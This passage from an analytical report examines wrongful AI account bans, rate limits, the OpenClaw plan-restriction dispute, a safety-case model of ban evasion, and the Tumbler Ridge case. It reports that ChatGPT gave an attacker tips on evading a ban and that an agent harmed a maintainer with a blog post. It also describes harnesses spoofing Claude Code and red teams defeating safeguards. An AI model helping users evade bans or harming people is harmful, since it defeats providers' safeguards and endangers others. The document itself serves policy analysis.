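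The share of bans overturned on appeal understates how often providers ban the wrong account, because some wrongly banned users never appeal. They may open an account with a competitor, fail to find the appeal form, or expect an automatic rejection. Their bans remain in the total and look like correct decisions. Wrongly rejected appeals also lower the figure, since a reviewer who repeats the monitor's mistake leaves an innocent user counted as a confirmed violator.

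If every overturned ban was a mistake, the number of mistaken bans equals the number of overturned bans divided by the product of the share of wrongly banned users who appeal and the share of their appeals that succeed. Nobody outside Anthropic knows either share, so the combinations below are only illustrations.

| Wrongly banned users who appeal | Their appeals that succeed | Mistaken bans, January–June 2026 | Share of all bans |
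|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 42,000 | 0.4% |
| 50% | 90% | 93,000 | 0.8% |
| 20% | 50% | 420,000 | 3.7% |
| 10% | 35% | 1.2 million | 10.5% |

None of these rows is implausible. Even the lowest would mean that Anthropic wrongly banned about 230 people a day. That number could be slightly too high, because a reviewer may restore a real violator's account to give them a second chance. Timing adds a smaller error, because a reviewer may decide an appeal in a later half-year than the ban.

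Overturn rates are also hard to compare between companies. According to the European Commission, online platforms in the EU have reversed 30 per cent of the 165 million moderation decisions that users appealed through the platforms' own procedures, almost three times Anthropic's rate for 2026. But those decisions include removing or hiding single posts as well as closing accounts, and a low overturn rate can mean either that a company made few wrong bans or that it reviewed appeals carelessly.

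### OpenAI's suspensions of 5 June 2026

A provider can also discover its own mistake and restore accounts without waiting for appeals, as OpenAI did on 5 June 2026. According to IsDown's *Outage in OpenAI* (2026), a copy of the company's status updates, OpenAI began investigating at 1.26 pm. Just under two hours later, it announced that an issue had "caused some user accounts to be incorrectly suspended". It declared all services recovered at 4.09 pm, but at 9.19 pm it was still finding affected users and repairing their subscriptions and credits. It did not say how many accounts were affected or what caused the error.

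The formula for precision doesn't help much with an incident like this, because it describes a monitor that works as designed and makes a predictable share of mistakes. A fault in the system can suspend many innocent users within minutes. Such errors may also never appear in appeal figures, since a provider that wrongly suspended 50,000 people and restored every account that evening could still report an overturn rate of zero.

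Appealing quickly may have been a disadvantage. In *Banned for no reason, terrible support*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, Madbaron (2026) described appealing at once and receiving an automatic rejection. According to Madbaron, OpenAI later restored everyone who had not appealed, but support said it could not override a final decision on an appeal. OpenAI's forum staff disputed part of this, replying that Madbaron had lost the account a day before the mass suspension and that a specialised team had reviewed the case by hand. Outsiders cannot check which version is right.

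The same staff member dated the mass suspension to 5 July, almost certainly by mistake. The status updates are from 5 June, which was a Friday, while 5 July was a Sunday. Madbaron remembered the bans coming on a Thursday, which fits the staff member's remark that Madbaron's ban came a day earlier.

### Complaints without an established cause

Another run of complaints began around 25 June. In *Pro 20x Account Deactivated Due to Potential Guardrail False Positives*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a subscriber reported losing an account used for security work, although OpenAI had already approved them for Trusted Access for Cyber, its programme for vetted security specialists. Others described similar losses, and one said OpenAI had accused them of "Cyber Abuse" and rejected their appeal within ten minutes.

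Forum staff replied that the company was investigating but gave no cause in the thread. One user later quoted an email in which OpenAI admitted that it had "incorrectly deactivated" their account. The user had paid on 7 June, lost access on 25 June, and later found the account on the free plan. If the quotation is accurate, at least one of these deactivations was a mistake, but this is weak evidence about the rest.

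The users disagreed about the cause. Some blamed an oversensitive security monitor. One suspected a billing fault with subscriptions bought through Google Play, and another pointed to a problem that OpenAI had acknowledged in its abuse and fraud detection at about the same time. *Pro account mistakenly banned on June 25* (2026) suggests that either the monitor or a fault in the records of subscriptions and account status might be responsible. Nobody has shown that these cases share a cause or are connected with the fault of 5 June.

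In the complaint *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*, tanwe reports that OpenAI closed a recruiter's account after the recruiter pasted in the CVs of candidates for security jobs. The CVs contained terms such as "exploit development" because the candidates had done such work for clients who had authorised it. The recruiter's explanation, that a classifier reacted to these terms, is a guess. OpenAI moved the case to a private support ticket, so the outcome is not public.

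The guess is plausible, and it shows how a single false-positive rate can hide a much higher rate in one group. In the invented example, the monitor flagged 0.5 per cent of innocent users. Suppose that 20,000 of the innocent users work in computer security and that the monitor flags a fifth of them because their requests resemble an attacker's. They account for 4,000 of the 49,950 false flags, and the rate for everybody else is 0.46 per cent. A provider could truthfully publish the overall rate of 0.5 per cent while one security specialist in five faced a ban.

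Complaints rose again from 7 November. VPNLab's *ChatGPT is deactivating accounts without warning, even $200 Pro subscribers* (2026), an article on a site about virtual private networks (VPNs), collected several of them, partly from a Chinese technology site. One subscriber, who belonged to an access programme for security specialists and protected the account with a physical key, suspected that connecting through VPN servers in different regions had caused the ban. Another said they had never had a second account, but that OpenAI had linked theirs to one it had banned before. A customer of about four years said OpenAI had rejected a detailed appeal in about a minute.

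By 8 November, OpenAI had not explained these deactivations or said how many accounts it had closed. Some of the deactivations may have been correct, since the company does not allow access from certain countries and a VPN can hide a user's location. VPNLab notes that there is no evidence the cases were part of a single enforcement action.

Forum complaints can't be used to calculate how often providers ban the wrong account. Users who broke the rules also post angry complaints, most wrongly banned users never post, and busy threads attract people with unrelated problems. Complaints are more useful for identifying the kinds of work that a monitoring system might misclassify, and providers could use them to choose test cases.

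### Which companies publish enforcement figures

Anthropic's totals allow only incomplete calculations, and few outsiders can do even those. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on 100 questions about what they disclose. The average score fell from 58 a year earlier to about 41, although the researchers had also made several questions stricter and changed the list of companies.

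One new question in the index was whether a company publishes statistics on how it enforces its acceptable use policy. It is one of five questions about such policies, and only Anthropic earned all five points. Meta earned two, which must have been the points for stating who may use its models and for what, since every company earned those. Meta therefore did not earn the point for enforcement statistics. The published scores do not show whether the other 11 companies did. IBM missed one of the five points, although its total of 95 was the highest in the index's history.

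OpenAI satisfied three. Wan and colleagues also found that OpenAI had become less open about how it enforces its rules. In 2024 it described its mix of human reviewers and automated systems and its use of warnings, suspensions and bans, but its 2025 safety report for the o3 model contained much less of this information. OpenAI's reports on its 2026 models again describe the process in some detail, but the description does not show how often the process goes wrong.

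The index does not measure the accuracy of bans either. A company can earn the point by disclosing its total number of bans, and the 2025 edition dropped earlier questions on whether companies justify their enforcement decisions and allow appeals. The December 2025 edition is the latest listed on the project's page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

A more recent review, Partnership on AI's 2026 report, rated progress on reporting incidents and policy violations as "moderate" among the leading companies and "limited" among the rest. The report covered 13 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, according to *Report on foundation model impacts released* (Smith, 2026).

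OpenAI's main transparency page, *Trust & transparency*, gives no totals for banned accounts, appeals or overturned bans. It does list the number of government requests for user data and the number of child-safety reports OpenAI made to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which was 126,597 in the first half of 2026.

Under the Digital Services Act, an EU law on online services, companies file standardised tables on content moderation. These provide more data but don't show how often the wrong account is banned. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that the company counts warnings as suspensions and that one piece of content can lead to several recorded actions, so adding up the entries would not give the number of people who lost their accounts.

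The European reports also leave out much of the activity that matters most for agents. OpenAI's report covers ChatGPT, its video generator and its developer forum, among other services, but not the API through which outside harnesses reach its models. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only certain features of Claude.ai, from May to December 2025. Anthropic says the required format is "not always suitable" for such a service, which is a reasonable complaint because the law was written for platforms where users publish things for one another.

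### How an audit could find the error rate

A random audit would measure what share of all bans are wrong, which appeals cannot. An auditor would draw a random sample from all bans, appealed or not, and give the evidence to reviewers who did not know the outcome of any appeal. Two reviewers would judge each case separately, and a third would settle disagreements. Users who were discouraged from appealing would then count as much as those who persisted, and bulk fake accounts would count in proportion to their share of all bans.

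The sample need not be large. If reviewers examined 2,000 randomly chosen bans and found 5 per cent of them wrong, the true share would probably lie between 4 and 6 per cent. For Anthropic's bans in the first half of 2026, that would mean about 460,000 to 680,000 mistaken bans, a far narrower range than the one in the table. A sample of 2,000 is only half a per cent of the number of appeals the company received in those six months.

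The auditor should sample each ground for a ban separately. A single sample might consist almost entirely of bans for fake accounts and include only a few for hacking, where precision is likely to be lowest. Reviewing 2,000 cases for each of five grounds would require 10,000 reviews, still a small fraction of the number of appeals.

Finding the violators a provider misses is harder. In the invented example, the monitor misses 1,000 violators among more than 9.9 million unflagged accounts, so a random sample of 2,000 would probably contain none. An auditor would have to concentrate on accounts that came close to being flagged, and would still miss any violator who had raised no suspicion.

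Even without an audit, providers could publish figures that narrow the range. It would help most to break down bans, appeals and overturned bans by product and by reason for the ban. Separate figures for accounts that had paid, or had been active for at least a month, would exclude most throwaway accounts. Providers could also report how many accounts they restored without an appeal, so that the figures included incidents like OpenAI's on 5 June.

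Providers have some good reasons to be cautious about publishing detailed figures and allowing outside audits. The figures might show criminals which kinds of abuse a monitor rarely catches, and auditors would have to read private conversations. But totals published months later reveal little to an attacker, and auditors can work on the provider's premises under a duty of confidentiality.

Lack of access to evidence may be the bigger obstacle. Appeals Centre Europe, which settles disputes between users and online platforms out of court, describes the problem in its *Transparency Report* (2026) for the year to March 2026. In the vast majority of its cases about suspended accounts, platforms were "unable or unwilling" to supply the content it needed for an independent review. Anyone auditing an AI provider would have the same difficulty with customers under zero data retention.

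## Rate limits and plan restrictions on agents

Rate limits count requests without interpreting them. This avoids errors a monitor can make, such as mistaking a security tester for a criminal, but the limits slow both equally. Providers set them mainly to share scarce computing capacity. Anthropic and Google have also barred outside agents from their subscription plans, which led to a dispute over OpenClaw that ran through most of 2026.

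### Kinds of limit

The shortest limits cap how many requests an account may send per minute, or how many tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes. Agents tend to reach a token cap quickly, because a harness that resends its whole record makes each request longer than the last. A concurrency limit caps the number of requests in progress at once. An account that may run five at a time, each lasting 30 seconds, can complete ten a minute. Such limits protect the servers from surges but still allow a large total, since ten requests a minute is 14,400 a day.

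Limits over longer periods restrict that total. According to Anthropic's *Manage usage credits for paid Claude plans*, most plans have one limit that resets every five hours and another that resets weekly. The expensive Max and Ultra plans also have a separate weekly limit for Fable, Anthropic's strongest model. Subscribers who reach a limit can wait or pay API prices for further use, up to a monthly spending cap. They set the cap themselves and can choose "unlimited", so it protects them from a runaway agent's bill but not other people from the agent's actions.

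Anthropic introduced the weekly limits on 28 August 2025 for subscribers paying $20 to $200 a month. Tech.co's *New Rate Limit Introduced For Anthropic’s Claude* attributes them mainly to people who ran Claude Code "continuously in the background, 24/7". The company also wanted to stop subscribers sharing accounts and reselling access. The five-hour limit had done little to curb these practices because it resets several times a day, including while the subscriber is asleep.

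A plan restriction controls which programs may use a subscription. When a subscriber logs in to Claude Code, the program receives an OAuth credential, a piece of secret text that Anthropic's servers use to identify which plan to charge. An outside harness can send the same credential, and if it also imitates the way Claude Code identifies itself, the servers may not be able to distinguish the two. An API key works with any program, but the customer pays for every token.

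### How many accounts a cap costs

A cap on requests can slow misuse mainly when the misuse needs many of them. If an operation needs V requests a day and the provider allows each account L, the operator needs V/L accounts, rounded up. Suppose L is 1,000. A scam agent that makes 50,000 requests a day to write to strangers and answer those who reply needs 50 accounts. Someone who needs 60 requests to finish a harmful project needs one account and uses 6 per cent of a single day's allowance.

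Lowering the cap would not solve this. The provider would have to allow no more than nine requests a day to stretch those 60 answers over a week, which would make the model useless to almost everyone. OpenAI expects serious help with hacking to take dozens or hundreds of exchanges, which also fits under the cap. The agent that attacked the Matplotlib maintainer did its damage with one blog post.

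Limits can therefore slow harms that depend on volume, such as mass fraud, spam and the bulk collection of a model's answers to train a rival model. They do very little where a few good answers are enough to cause harm. A patient scammer can also get around them, since one account could make the 50,000 calls over 50 days. Fifty accounts at $20 each would cost $1,000 a month, which a profitable scammer could easily afford, so the main obstacle is keeping that many accounts open without the provider linking them.

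A cap also slows misuse, which gives the provider more time to detect it. If detection takes two days, an account capped at 1,000 calls a day will have made at most 2,000 calls by then, while an uncapped agent making one call a second will have made 172,800. This helps only if someone is monitoring use and the harm takes longer than detection, and the 60-answer project would take only an hour at one answer a minute.

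Heavy use can be weak evidence that a customer is breaking a provider's rules. In July 2025, staff of the code editor Cursor told a customer in the forum thread *Just confused on usage in this new plan* that the customer's requests had averaged one every 90 seconds, day and night. That is 960 a day, just under the cap in the example. The staff took it as a sign of automation or a shared account, neither of which Cursor allowed. The customer replied that they had connected only from home and the office and worked a lot.

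### Why flat prices and tireless agents conflict

A flat price works as long as most subscribers use much less than they are allowed. According to Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026), a person sends dozens or perhaps hundreds of prompts a day, while a coding agent can generate thousands of requests. In *Tell HN*, a Hacker News thread that firloop started by posting an email from Anthropic about outside harnesses, another user guessed that a typical subscriber uses about 15 per cent of the maximum and an OpenClaw user at least six times as much.

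Using that guess, suppose a plan costs $200 a month and its full allowance costs the provider $1,000 to serve. An ordinary subscriber costs $150 to serve, leaving a $50 profit. An agent that uses 90 per cent of the allowance costs $900, and the $700 loss cancels the profit from 14 ordinary subscribers. The plan loses money if more than one subscriber in 15 runs such an agent.

This explains why a provider would act, but not why it would ban particular programs. Another user in the same discussion objected that the plans already had hard limits, which Anthropic could have lowered if they were too generous. Lower limits would hurt people who work in short bursts. To avoid that, heavy use around the clock could count more towards the limit, whatever program it came from, as a third user suggested. Anthropic's answer is that outside harnesses cost more for the same work, because its own programs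 are built to reuse text that the servers have already processed. This supports charging their use at a higher rate more than it supports excluding them.

### The OpenClaw dispute

The conflict became public in January 2026, when Anthropic blocked harnesses that posed as Claude Code. The best known was OpenCode, an open-source coding agent. VentureBeat reported that Thariq Shihipar, who works on Claude Code, announced that Anthropic had "tightened our safeguards against spoofing the Claude Code harness". Shihipar said outside harnesses caused bugs and usage patterns that the company could not diagnose. The company's abuse filters had also automatically banned some users by mistake, and it was reversing those bans. One developer called the crackdown "the gentlest it could've been", because people generally got a polite message and kept their accounts.

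Google was harsher. It began restricting subscribers who had connected OpenClaw to their plans between 12 and 14 February, according to the timeline in *Anthropic's Third-Party Claude Crackdown*. Many were using the credential for Antigravity, Google's coding tool, and some paid $250 a month. Varun Mohan, who runs Antigravity, blamed a "massive increase in malicious usage" that had degraded the service for other users. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that Google had picked accounts where most of the activity came from outside Antigravity, in many cases over 90 per cent of it. Some users said they had lost their whole Google accounts, but Google told VentureBeat that it had cut off only access to Antigravity.

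Mohan conceded that some of these subscribers had not known about the rule and promised them a way to regain access. Google's staff later used a thread on the company's developer forum, *Account Restricted Without WARNING*, to announce the automatic reinstatement of all affected accounts. The rule remained in force, and when a subscriber asked whether they could now use OpenClaw, a reply quoted the clause that forbade it.

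Anthropic put its own rule in writing between 17 and 20 February, in new consumer terms that allowed subscription credentials only in Claude Code and on Claude.ai and required an API key for everything else. By then the dispute also involved a rival, OpenAI, which had announced on 15 February that it was hiring Peter Steinberger, the creator of OpenClaw. In a post quoted by Business Today (2026), Steinberger still spoke better of Anthropic than of Google, calling Google's bans "pretty draconian" and adding that "even Anthropic pings me and is nice about issues".

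That changed in April. In the email that firloop posted, Anthropic told subscribers that from 4 April they could no longer use their plan limits in outside harnesses, starting with OpenClaw. They could keep using OpenClaw with their Claude accounts if they paid for it separately. Anthropic wrote that these tools put "an outsized strain" on its systems and that it had to prioritize customers of its core products. The Next Web (2026) reported that Steinberger called the decision a betrayal of open-source developers, and put the rise in some users' costs at up to 50 times. Anthropic also banned Steinberger that month, but soon reversed the ban. Because he now worked for OpenAI, even an accidental ban was likely to look like an attack on a competitor.

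In May, Anthropic announced that outside agents could return to paid plans, drawing on a separate monthly credit. Many subscribers objected, and OpenAI offered new business customers two free months of Codex. Anthropic paused the change on 15 June. The notice in its *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* added that outside apps "still" drew on subscription limits, which seems to contradict the April email. The notice also conflicts with Invidious Musings' *[PSA] Anthropic's Method to Losing Goodwill in a Few Easy Steps* (2026), a July blog post in which a subscriber reports that an outside harness called Pi was still billed per token.

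In an update of 7 October, Anthropic gave Max, Ultra and Team subscribers a monthly API credit and confirmed that the flat price still covers its Agent SDK (a toolkit for building agents) and "claude -p" (a command that lets a script run Claude Code). Anthropic still forbids developers to offer a Claude.ai login in their own applications, according to its *Legal and compliance* page. Subscribers can therefore run an automated agent on a flat-price plan if the agent runs through Anthropic's software.

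Google loosened its rules at the start of December, after another suspension. *Google Antigravity and Gemini Neon* (Copes, 2026) describes how a developer lost a Google account in late November and then got it back. Elon Musk and Tim Sweeney, the head of Epic Games, noticed the case, and other developers publicly questioned whether to use Gemini with their main accounts. *Google makes an important promise after account ban controversy* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Google's new terms limit the penalty for breaking Antigravity's rules to loss of access to Antigravity. The terms also allow supported outside tools and coding agents.

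That promise concerns Antigravity. Gemini CLI, Google's command-line tool, has separate terms. In August, its *License, Terms of Service, and Privacy Notices* still listed using OpenClaw with a Gemini CLI login as grounds for terminating "your account", without specifying which account.

### Whether the restrictions make agents safer

Anthropic and Google justified their restrictions by citing capacity, cost, reliability and the terms of service. VentureBeat noted that Google did not present its move as a security measure, and Mohan's complaint about "malicious usage" concerned overloaded servers. OpenClaw also raises real safety worries, as the gym case showed, and one user in the Hacker News discussion called it a "walking attack surface".

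The rules are also poorly designed as a safety measure. After 4 April, a subscriber could still run the same OpenClaw agent on the same model, with the same access to their email and files, if they paid by the token. A subscriber who stayed with Claude Code could leave it working all night at the flat price. A rule meant to prevent harm would depend on what an agent may do unsupervised, such as whether it can send messages or delete files without asking, and would also apply to the provider's own programs.

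These restrictions could still improve safety, most plainly by making agents more expensive to run. *OpenClaw Is Dead*, from the research firm Forrester, puts the metered cost of a personal OpenClaw assistant at $25 to $50 a day, which its analyst found unacceptable. If many hobbyists agree, fewer agents will run unattended and there will be fewer accidents. The price gives no such reason to stop to a criminal who earns more than that from an agent or pays with a stolen card.

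The better argument for plan restrictions is that they help a provider see what agents are doing. In its own program, a provider knows which software is running, sets the pace and controls the environment in which the agent executes code. When another harness is disguised as Claude Code, the records are misleading, and an investigator may mistake an outside agent's behaviour for a fault in the provider's product. The ban on resale also helps, because strangers who share one subscription are as hard to tell apart as the users of an application that sends no safety identifiers.

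However, the restriction does not necessarily move agents into the provider's own program. Some go to the API, where the provider may have less control. OpenAI, for instance, cannot always pause an agent there. Others leave the provider altogether, so it no longer sees what they do. Within days of Anthropic's January block, OpenCode's creator announced that the project would work with OpenAI to let Codex subscribers use their plans in OpenCode.

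Critics suspect the real aim was to hold back competitors. David Heinemeier Hansson, creator of the web framework Ruby on Rails, called the January block a "paranoid attempt to force devs into Claude Code". VentureBeat pointed out that Google's crackdown came about a week after Steinberger moved to OpenAI, and that it cut off an OpenAI-backed tool from Google's best models.

The timing is weaker evidence than it looks. Google's first restrictions apparently came a day or more before OpenAI announced the hire, and Anthropic had blocked OpenCode a month earlier. The capacity shortage also seems to have been real. Axios described Anthropic as struggling to secure enough computing power, partly because the heaviest users of agents preferred its models. But whatever the rules are for, they favour the provider's own programs. A subscriber who prefers OpenCode to Claude Code has to pay much more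 to use it with the same model, and a small developer cannot match a subsidy that the provider gives only to its own programs.

In other cases Anthropic has openly cut off competitors' access to its models. Its commercial terms forbid customers to build competing products with Claude. In August 2025, it withdrew OpenAI's access to the Claude API. OpenAI had reportedly been comparing its own models with Claude, including in safety tests, so enforcement for commercial reasons may have hindered some safety work. In January 2026, staff at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, lost access to the Claude models they had been using through Cursor. In a memo, an xAI co-founder attributed this to a policy that Anthropic was enforcing for all its major competitors.

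A company is entitled to protect its business, and nothing suggests that Anthropic or Google invented their capacity problems. But companies enforce these business limits with the same tools, and often the same vague language, that they use to ban dangerous users. A developer who has seen a subscriber with an unapproved harness called "malicious" has less reason to believe the word next time.

### What a paying customer is owed when the rules change

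Users who pay for a month or a year and build their work around the product have a stronger claim to fair treatment than users on a free plan. Paying users need enough notice to rearrange their work, a transition that keeps it running in the meantime, and a refund if the product is no longer the one they bought.

Anthropic gave very little notice in April. Its terms for the transition credit let subscribers claim it from 3 April, so most of them probably heard about the change a day or so before it took effect. The Forrester analyst seems to have read the email on the Saturday of the cutoff. In June 2025, Anthropic gave the coding tool Windsurf slightly more notice, just under a week, before withdrawing most of Windsurf's capacity. The company can give much longer notice when it isn't short of capacity. It published its new usage policy 35 days before it took effect.

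The compensation was better. Anthropic offered a credit worth one month's subscription, discounts of up to 30 per cent on further use bought in advance, and a refund for anyone who preferred to leave. But a heavy user spending $25 to $50 a day would have used up a Max subscriber's $100 or $200 credit in two to eight days. In that time, a user could hurriedly move an agent to another model but would hardly have time to test it.

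Google gave its subscribers no warning in February, and the need to act fast doesn't excuse that. Refusing OpenClaw's requests would have freed as much capacity as suspending the people who sent them, and subscribers could have kept using Antigravity as Google intended. If Google could calculate that over 90 per cent of an account's traffic came from outside, it could presumably have recognised and blocked much of that traffic. An error message would also have informed users who didn't know they were breaking a rule. One user in the forum thread said that OpenClaw had switched to the Antigravity login by default, without telling them.

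Notice also helps little if the rule is unclear. Anthropic states on its legal page that the advertised limits of its Pro and Max plans "assume ordinary, individual usage". The page doesn't define ordinary usage, so a subscriber can stay below the advertised limit and still not know whether they are within the rules. Anthropic also reserves the right on that page to enforce the restrictions on logins "without prior notice".

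Changes to the limits raise the same issue. Subscribers to Google's Ultra plan complained in *[Ultra] Why is “No weekly rate limit” no longer true?* that they had to wait days for their allowance to refresh, although Google advertised the plan as having no weekly limit. Google then changed the description to "Highest weekly rate limits". In September 2026, Claude Max subscribers filed a class action accusing Anthropic of misleading them about what their plan included, according to ClawBeat's *A new class action lawsuit questions whether Anthropic broke the law* (2026). Consumer law may or may not support such claims, but a company that uses a plan's limits to sell it should at least keep to them until the end of the period the customer has paid for.

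Anthropic's prepaid usage credits will generally expire after 12 months if bought from 7 December 2026, but those bought earlier will never expire. A provider could introduce a ban on outside harnesses in a similar way, by applying it to each subscriber from their next renewal. If it could not wait that long, it could slow the harnesses down in the meantime.

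## What a ban costs someone determined to return

Banned users can often evade a ban by getting another account, so how much the ban reduces risk depends on how long that takes and whether they are willing to spend the time. Someone who asked for malware on a whim may give up after the first ban, while a gang that earns money from its agents may accept lost accounts as a business expense.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) uses a model based on this idea as part of a safety case, a structured argument that an AI assistant's safeguards keep the risk of large-scale harm below a chosen level. In the model, safeguards make a harmful project take longer but never make it impossible, and some offenders give up before they finish.

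### Measuring a safeguard in days

The model starts from a success curve, p(t), which is the chance that an offender who spends time t on a project succeeds. It has three versions: p_none for a world without the assistant, p_pre for an assistant that answers every request, and p_post for the same assistant with safeguards. A second curve, f_T(t), describes how much time offenders are prepared to spend. Many might stop after three weeks, and a few might persist for a year. If offenders make a attempts a year and each success causes average damage D, the yearly risk is

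R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f_T(t) dt

The integral multiplies the chance of success at each length of time by the share of offenders who spend that long, then adds up the results. The risk the assistant adds, which the paper calls uplift, is R_post − R_none.

The paper's printed formula for R_none contains p_pre, almost certainly by mistake, since the paper defines p_none for this purpose. As printed, the formula would mean that an assistant with safeguards could never add risk, because safeguards can only delay an offender compared with p_pre.

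Two more quantities connect the curves. Q is the number of requests a day that an offender would make to an unprotected assistant, so r requests take r/Q days. E(r) is the extra time the offender needs to get past the safeguards for those r requests, including the time lost to bans. The model then sets

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

An offender who has collected r answers has the same chance of success with or without safeguards, but collecting them takes E(r) longer.

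To estimate E(r), the developer pays a red team, a group of testers who try to defeat the safeguards, and records how long they take. Banning these testers would leave them less time to search for jailbreaks and make the results fluctuate more. The developer therefore leaves their accounts open, tells them when it would have banned them, and adds a penalty to their recorded time. Clymer and colleagues use a second red team to estimate the size of this penalty by trying to get past the checks on new accounts. These testers cannot use illegal methods, so experts estimate how much time those would take. This is a weak point, because real offenders can use illegal methods and may well find them quickest.

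### Two bans on the way to 60 answers

Suppose a project needs 60 requests and the offender makes 10 a day. Without safeguards, the project takes six days. Suppose the provider bans the offender twice along the way. If getting a new account takes an hour, the bans add two hours. If it takes ten days, they add 20 days and the project takes 26.

The effect on risk depends on how long offenders keep trying to return. The table compares two invented groups. Half of the remaining impatient offenders give up every two weeks, while half of the remaining determined offenders give up every 20 weeks.

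| Cost of each new account | Length of the project | Impatient offenders who last that long | Determined offenders who last that long |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bans | 6 days | 74% | 97% |
| One hour | 6 days and 2 hours | 74% | 97% |
| Ten days | 26 days | 28% | 88% |

If the project fails without all 60 answers, the ten-day account removes almost two-thirds of the risk from the impatient group but less than a tenth from the determined group. The one-hour account makes almost no difference to either. This project is too short for the model by Clymer and colleagues, which counts only projects longer than two weeks, but the arithmetic works the same way for longer ones.

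Catching offenders more often achieves little while accounts are quick to replace. If each replacement took an hour, 20 bans would add less than a day of work. Making accounts harder to open does more, but it also makes signing up harder for honest newcomers, which is the main drawback of identity checks.

Wrongful bans are also more unfair when accounts are easy to replace. An offender who breaks Anthropic's rule against returning under another account loses only an hour, while a wrongly banned user who follows the rule loses access permanently unless an appeal succeeds.

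### Where the model stops working

The model covers only novices, whom Clymer and colleagues define as people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. It leaves out intelligence services, companies and organised criminals, who can pay others to get accounts for them.

The model also counts lost time as the only effect of safeguards on an offender. This may understate the effect of bans, because some people will stop for fear that the provider has identified them. But the model adds each delay to the length of the project as if the offender sat idle, which may overstate the effect, because someone waiting for an account can get on with other parts of the work.

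Another assumption, that an offender makes a fixed number of requests a day and would gain little from more, is less plausible for agents. An agent might make the 60 requests in an hour. Two ten-day delays would then make an hour's work take 20 days, a far larger proportional increase than in the example. But if the monitor takes two hours to react, the agent will have finished before the first ban.

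Clymer and colleagues consider how fast a developer must respond. In one simulation with example values, the risk takes three months to cross the acceptable limit after a universal jailbreak appears. Their hypothetical developer promises to fix such problems or restrict access within a month, so it has enough time. They say that the argument is hard to make for harms that need only a few requests, and they leave open how to handle harms that unfold too fast for such a response. The blog post that an agent published about the Matplotlib maintainer needed only a few requests, and its harm unfolded too fast for such a response.

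Most of the inputs are also expert guesses, and the paper calls the result a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters". The model is more reliable for comparing two ways of handling bans than for predicting harm. The number of attempts and the damage per success multiply the risk equally under both policies, so they cancel out of the ratio. The comparison then depends on how long evasion takes, which a provider can at least test, and how patient offenders are.

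### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, an attacker killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice-president for global policy, wrote to Canada's minister for AI that an automated system had flagged the account and human reviewers had then considered whether the user had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI closed the account but did not contact the police, because it had not found "credible and imminent planning".

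OpenAI also had a system for recognising banned users who come back. It missed the attacker's second account, which the company discovered only after the Canadian police had named the attacker, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026). OpenAI then passed the account to the police. O'Leary did not say when the attacker had opened it or how much they had used it, so outsiders cannot tell how long the ban delayed the attacker's return. The discovery suggests that something in the second account pointed to the attacker's name, and that the detection system had not linked the two accounts.

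In September 2026, the magazine Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT had given the attacker tips on avoiding another ban, according to MobileSyrup's *Report details disturbing ways ChatGPT aided the Tumbler Ridge shooter* (2026). The Canadian government said the report raised "serious questions", according to Vennavally-Rao's *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (2026). A model should refuse to give such help. A request for it is also useful evidence, because many people who ask how to get round a ban have already been banned. The provider could look for the earlier account and check why it was closed, but it should not assume guilt, since a user banned by mistake might ask the same question.

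The time-cost model barely applies here, because it describes offenders who need a long series of answers, and a person planning a shooting may need none. Closing the account also meant that OpenAI could no longer see what the user did next, unless it could recognise them when they returned. Of the company's options, only a report to the police could have led someone to intervene with the user directly.

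### When a provider should tell the police

OpenAI's test for reporting a user is still whether a threat is imminent and credible, but the company now accepts different evidence. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had consulted mental health, behavioural and law enforcement experts several months before the letter and had made its criteria more flexible. A user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack to be reported. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would have reported the account it banned in June 2025.

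If the change came several months before the letter, it probably came before the killings too. OpenAI could then have reviewed the accounts it had banned for violence under the stricter test. O'Leary did not mention such a review. A provider that loosens its criteria has good reason to start with banned accounts, because they are a fairly small group in which a human has already found a violation.

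OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) describes the review process in more detail. Trained staff look at a flagged conversation in context, including the user's behaviour over time. They send cases with signs of serious real-world harm for deeper investigation, and outside experts help with the hard ones. When OpenAI bans someone, it may also ban their other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones.

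British Columbia sued OpenAI in California in September, alleging that the company failed to warn police after flagging the Tumbler Ridge shooter's conversations (Tech Times UK, *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting*, 2026). The province's attorney general also accused the company of withholding the chats from the government (Weichel, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, 2026).

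Responding to such a case by requiring providers to report every violent conversation would mostly add false alarms, because future attackers are rare. Loosening the test for any rare offence has the same effect. Suppose staff review 20,000 violent-looking accounts a year, and 20 of them belong to future attackers. A strict test might report five of the attackers and 200 other people, while a looser one might report 15 attackers and 4,000 others. The looser test finds ten more attackers but also reports 3,800 more people by mistake, and the share of reports that concern a real attacker falls from 2.4 per cent to 0.4 per cent.

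These numbers are invented, and OpenAI has not published the real ones. Whether 380 mistaken reports for each extra attacker are acceptable depends largely on what the police do. They may be if an officer phones the family or checks whether the person has access to guns, but not if armed police break down the door. Reporting may also lead people with violent thoughts to stop talking about them to a chatbot that might have urged them to get help, a harm that no count of police visits would include.

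OpenAI has promised to work with the Canadian government on transparency about its reports to the police. The most useful figures would be the number of reports, the share that led the police to act, and the share that turned out to concern fiction, research or a passing remark. Without these figures, the public will learn almost nothing about the harmless people a provider reports, though it will hear about attackers the provider failed to report.

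### Bans that come after the answer

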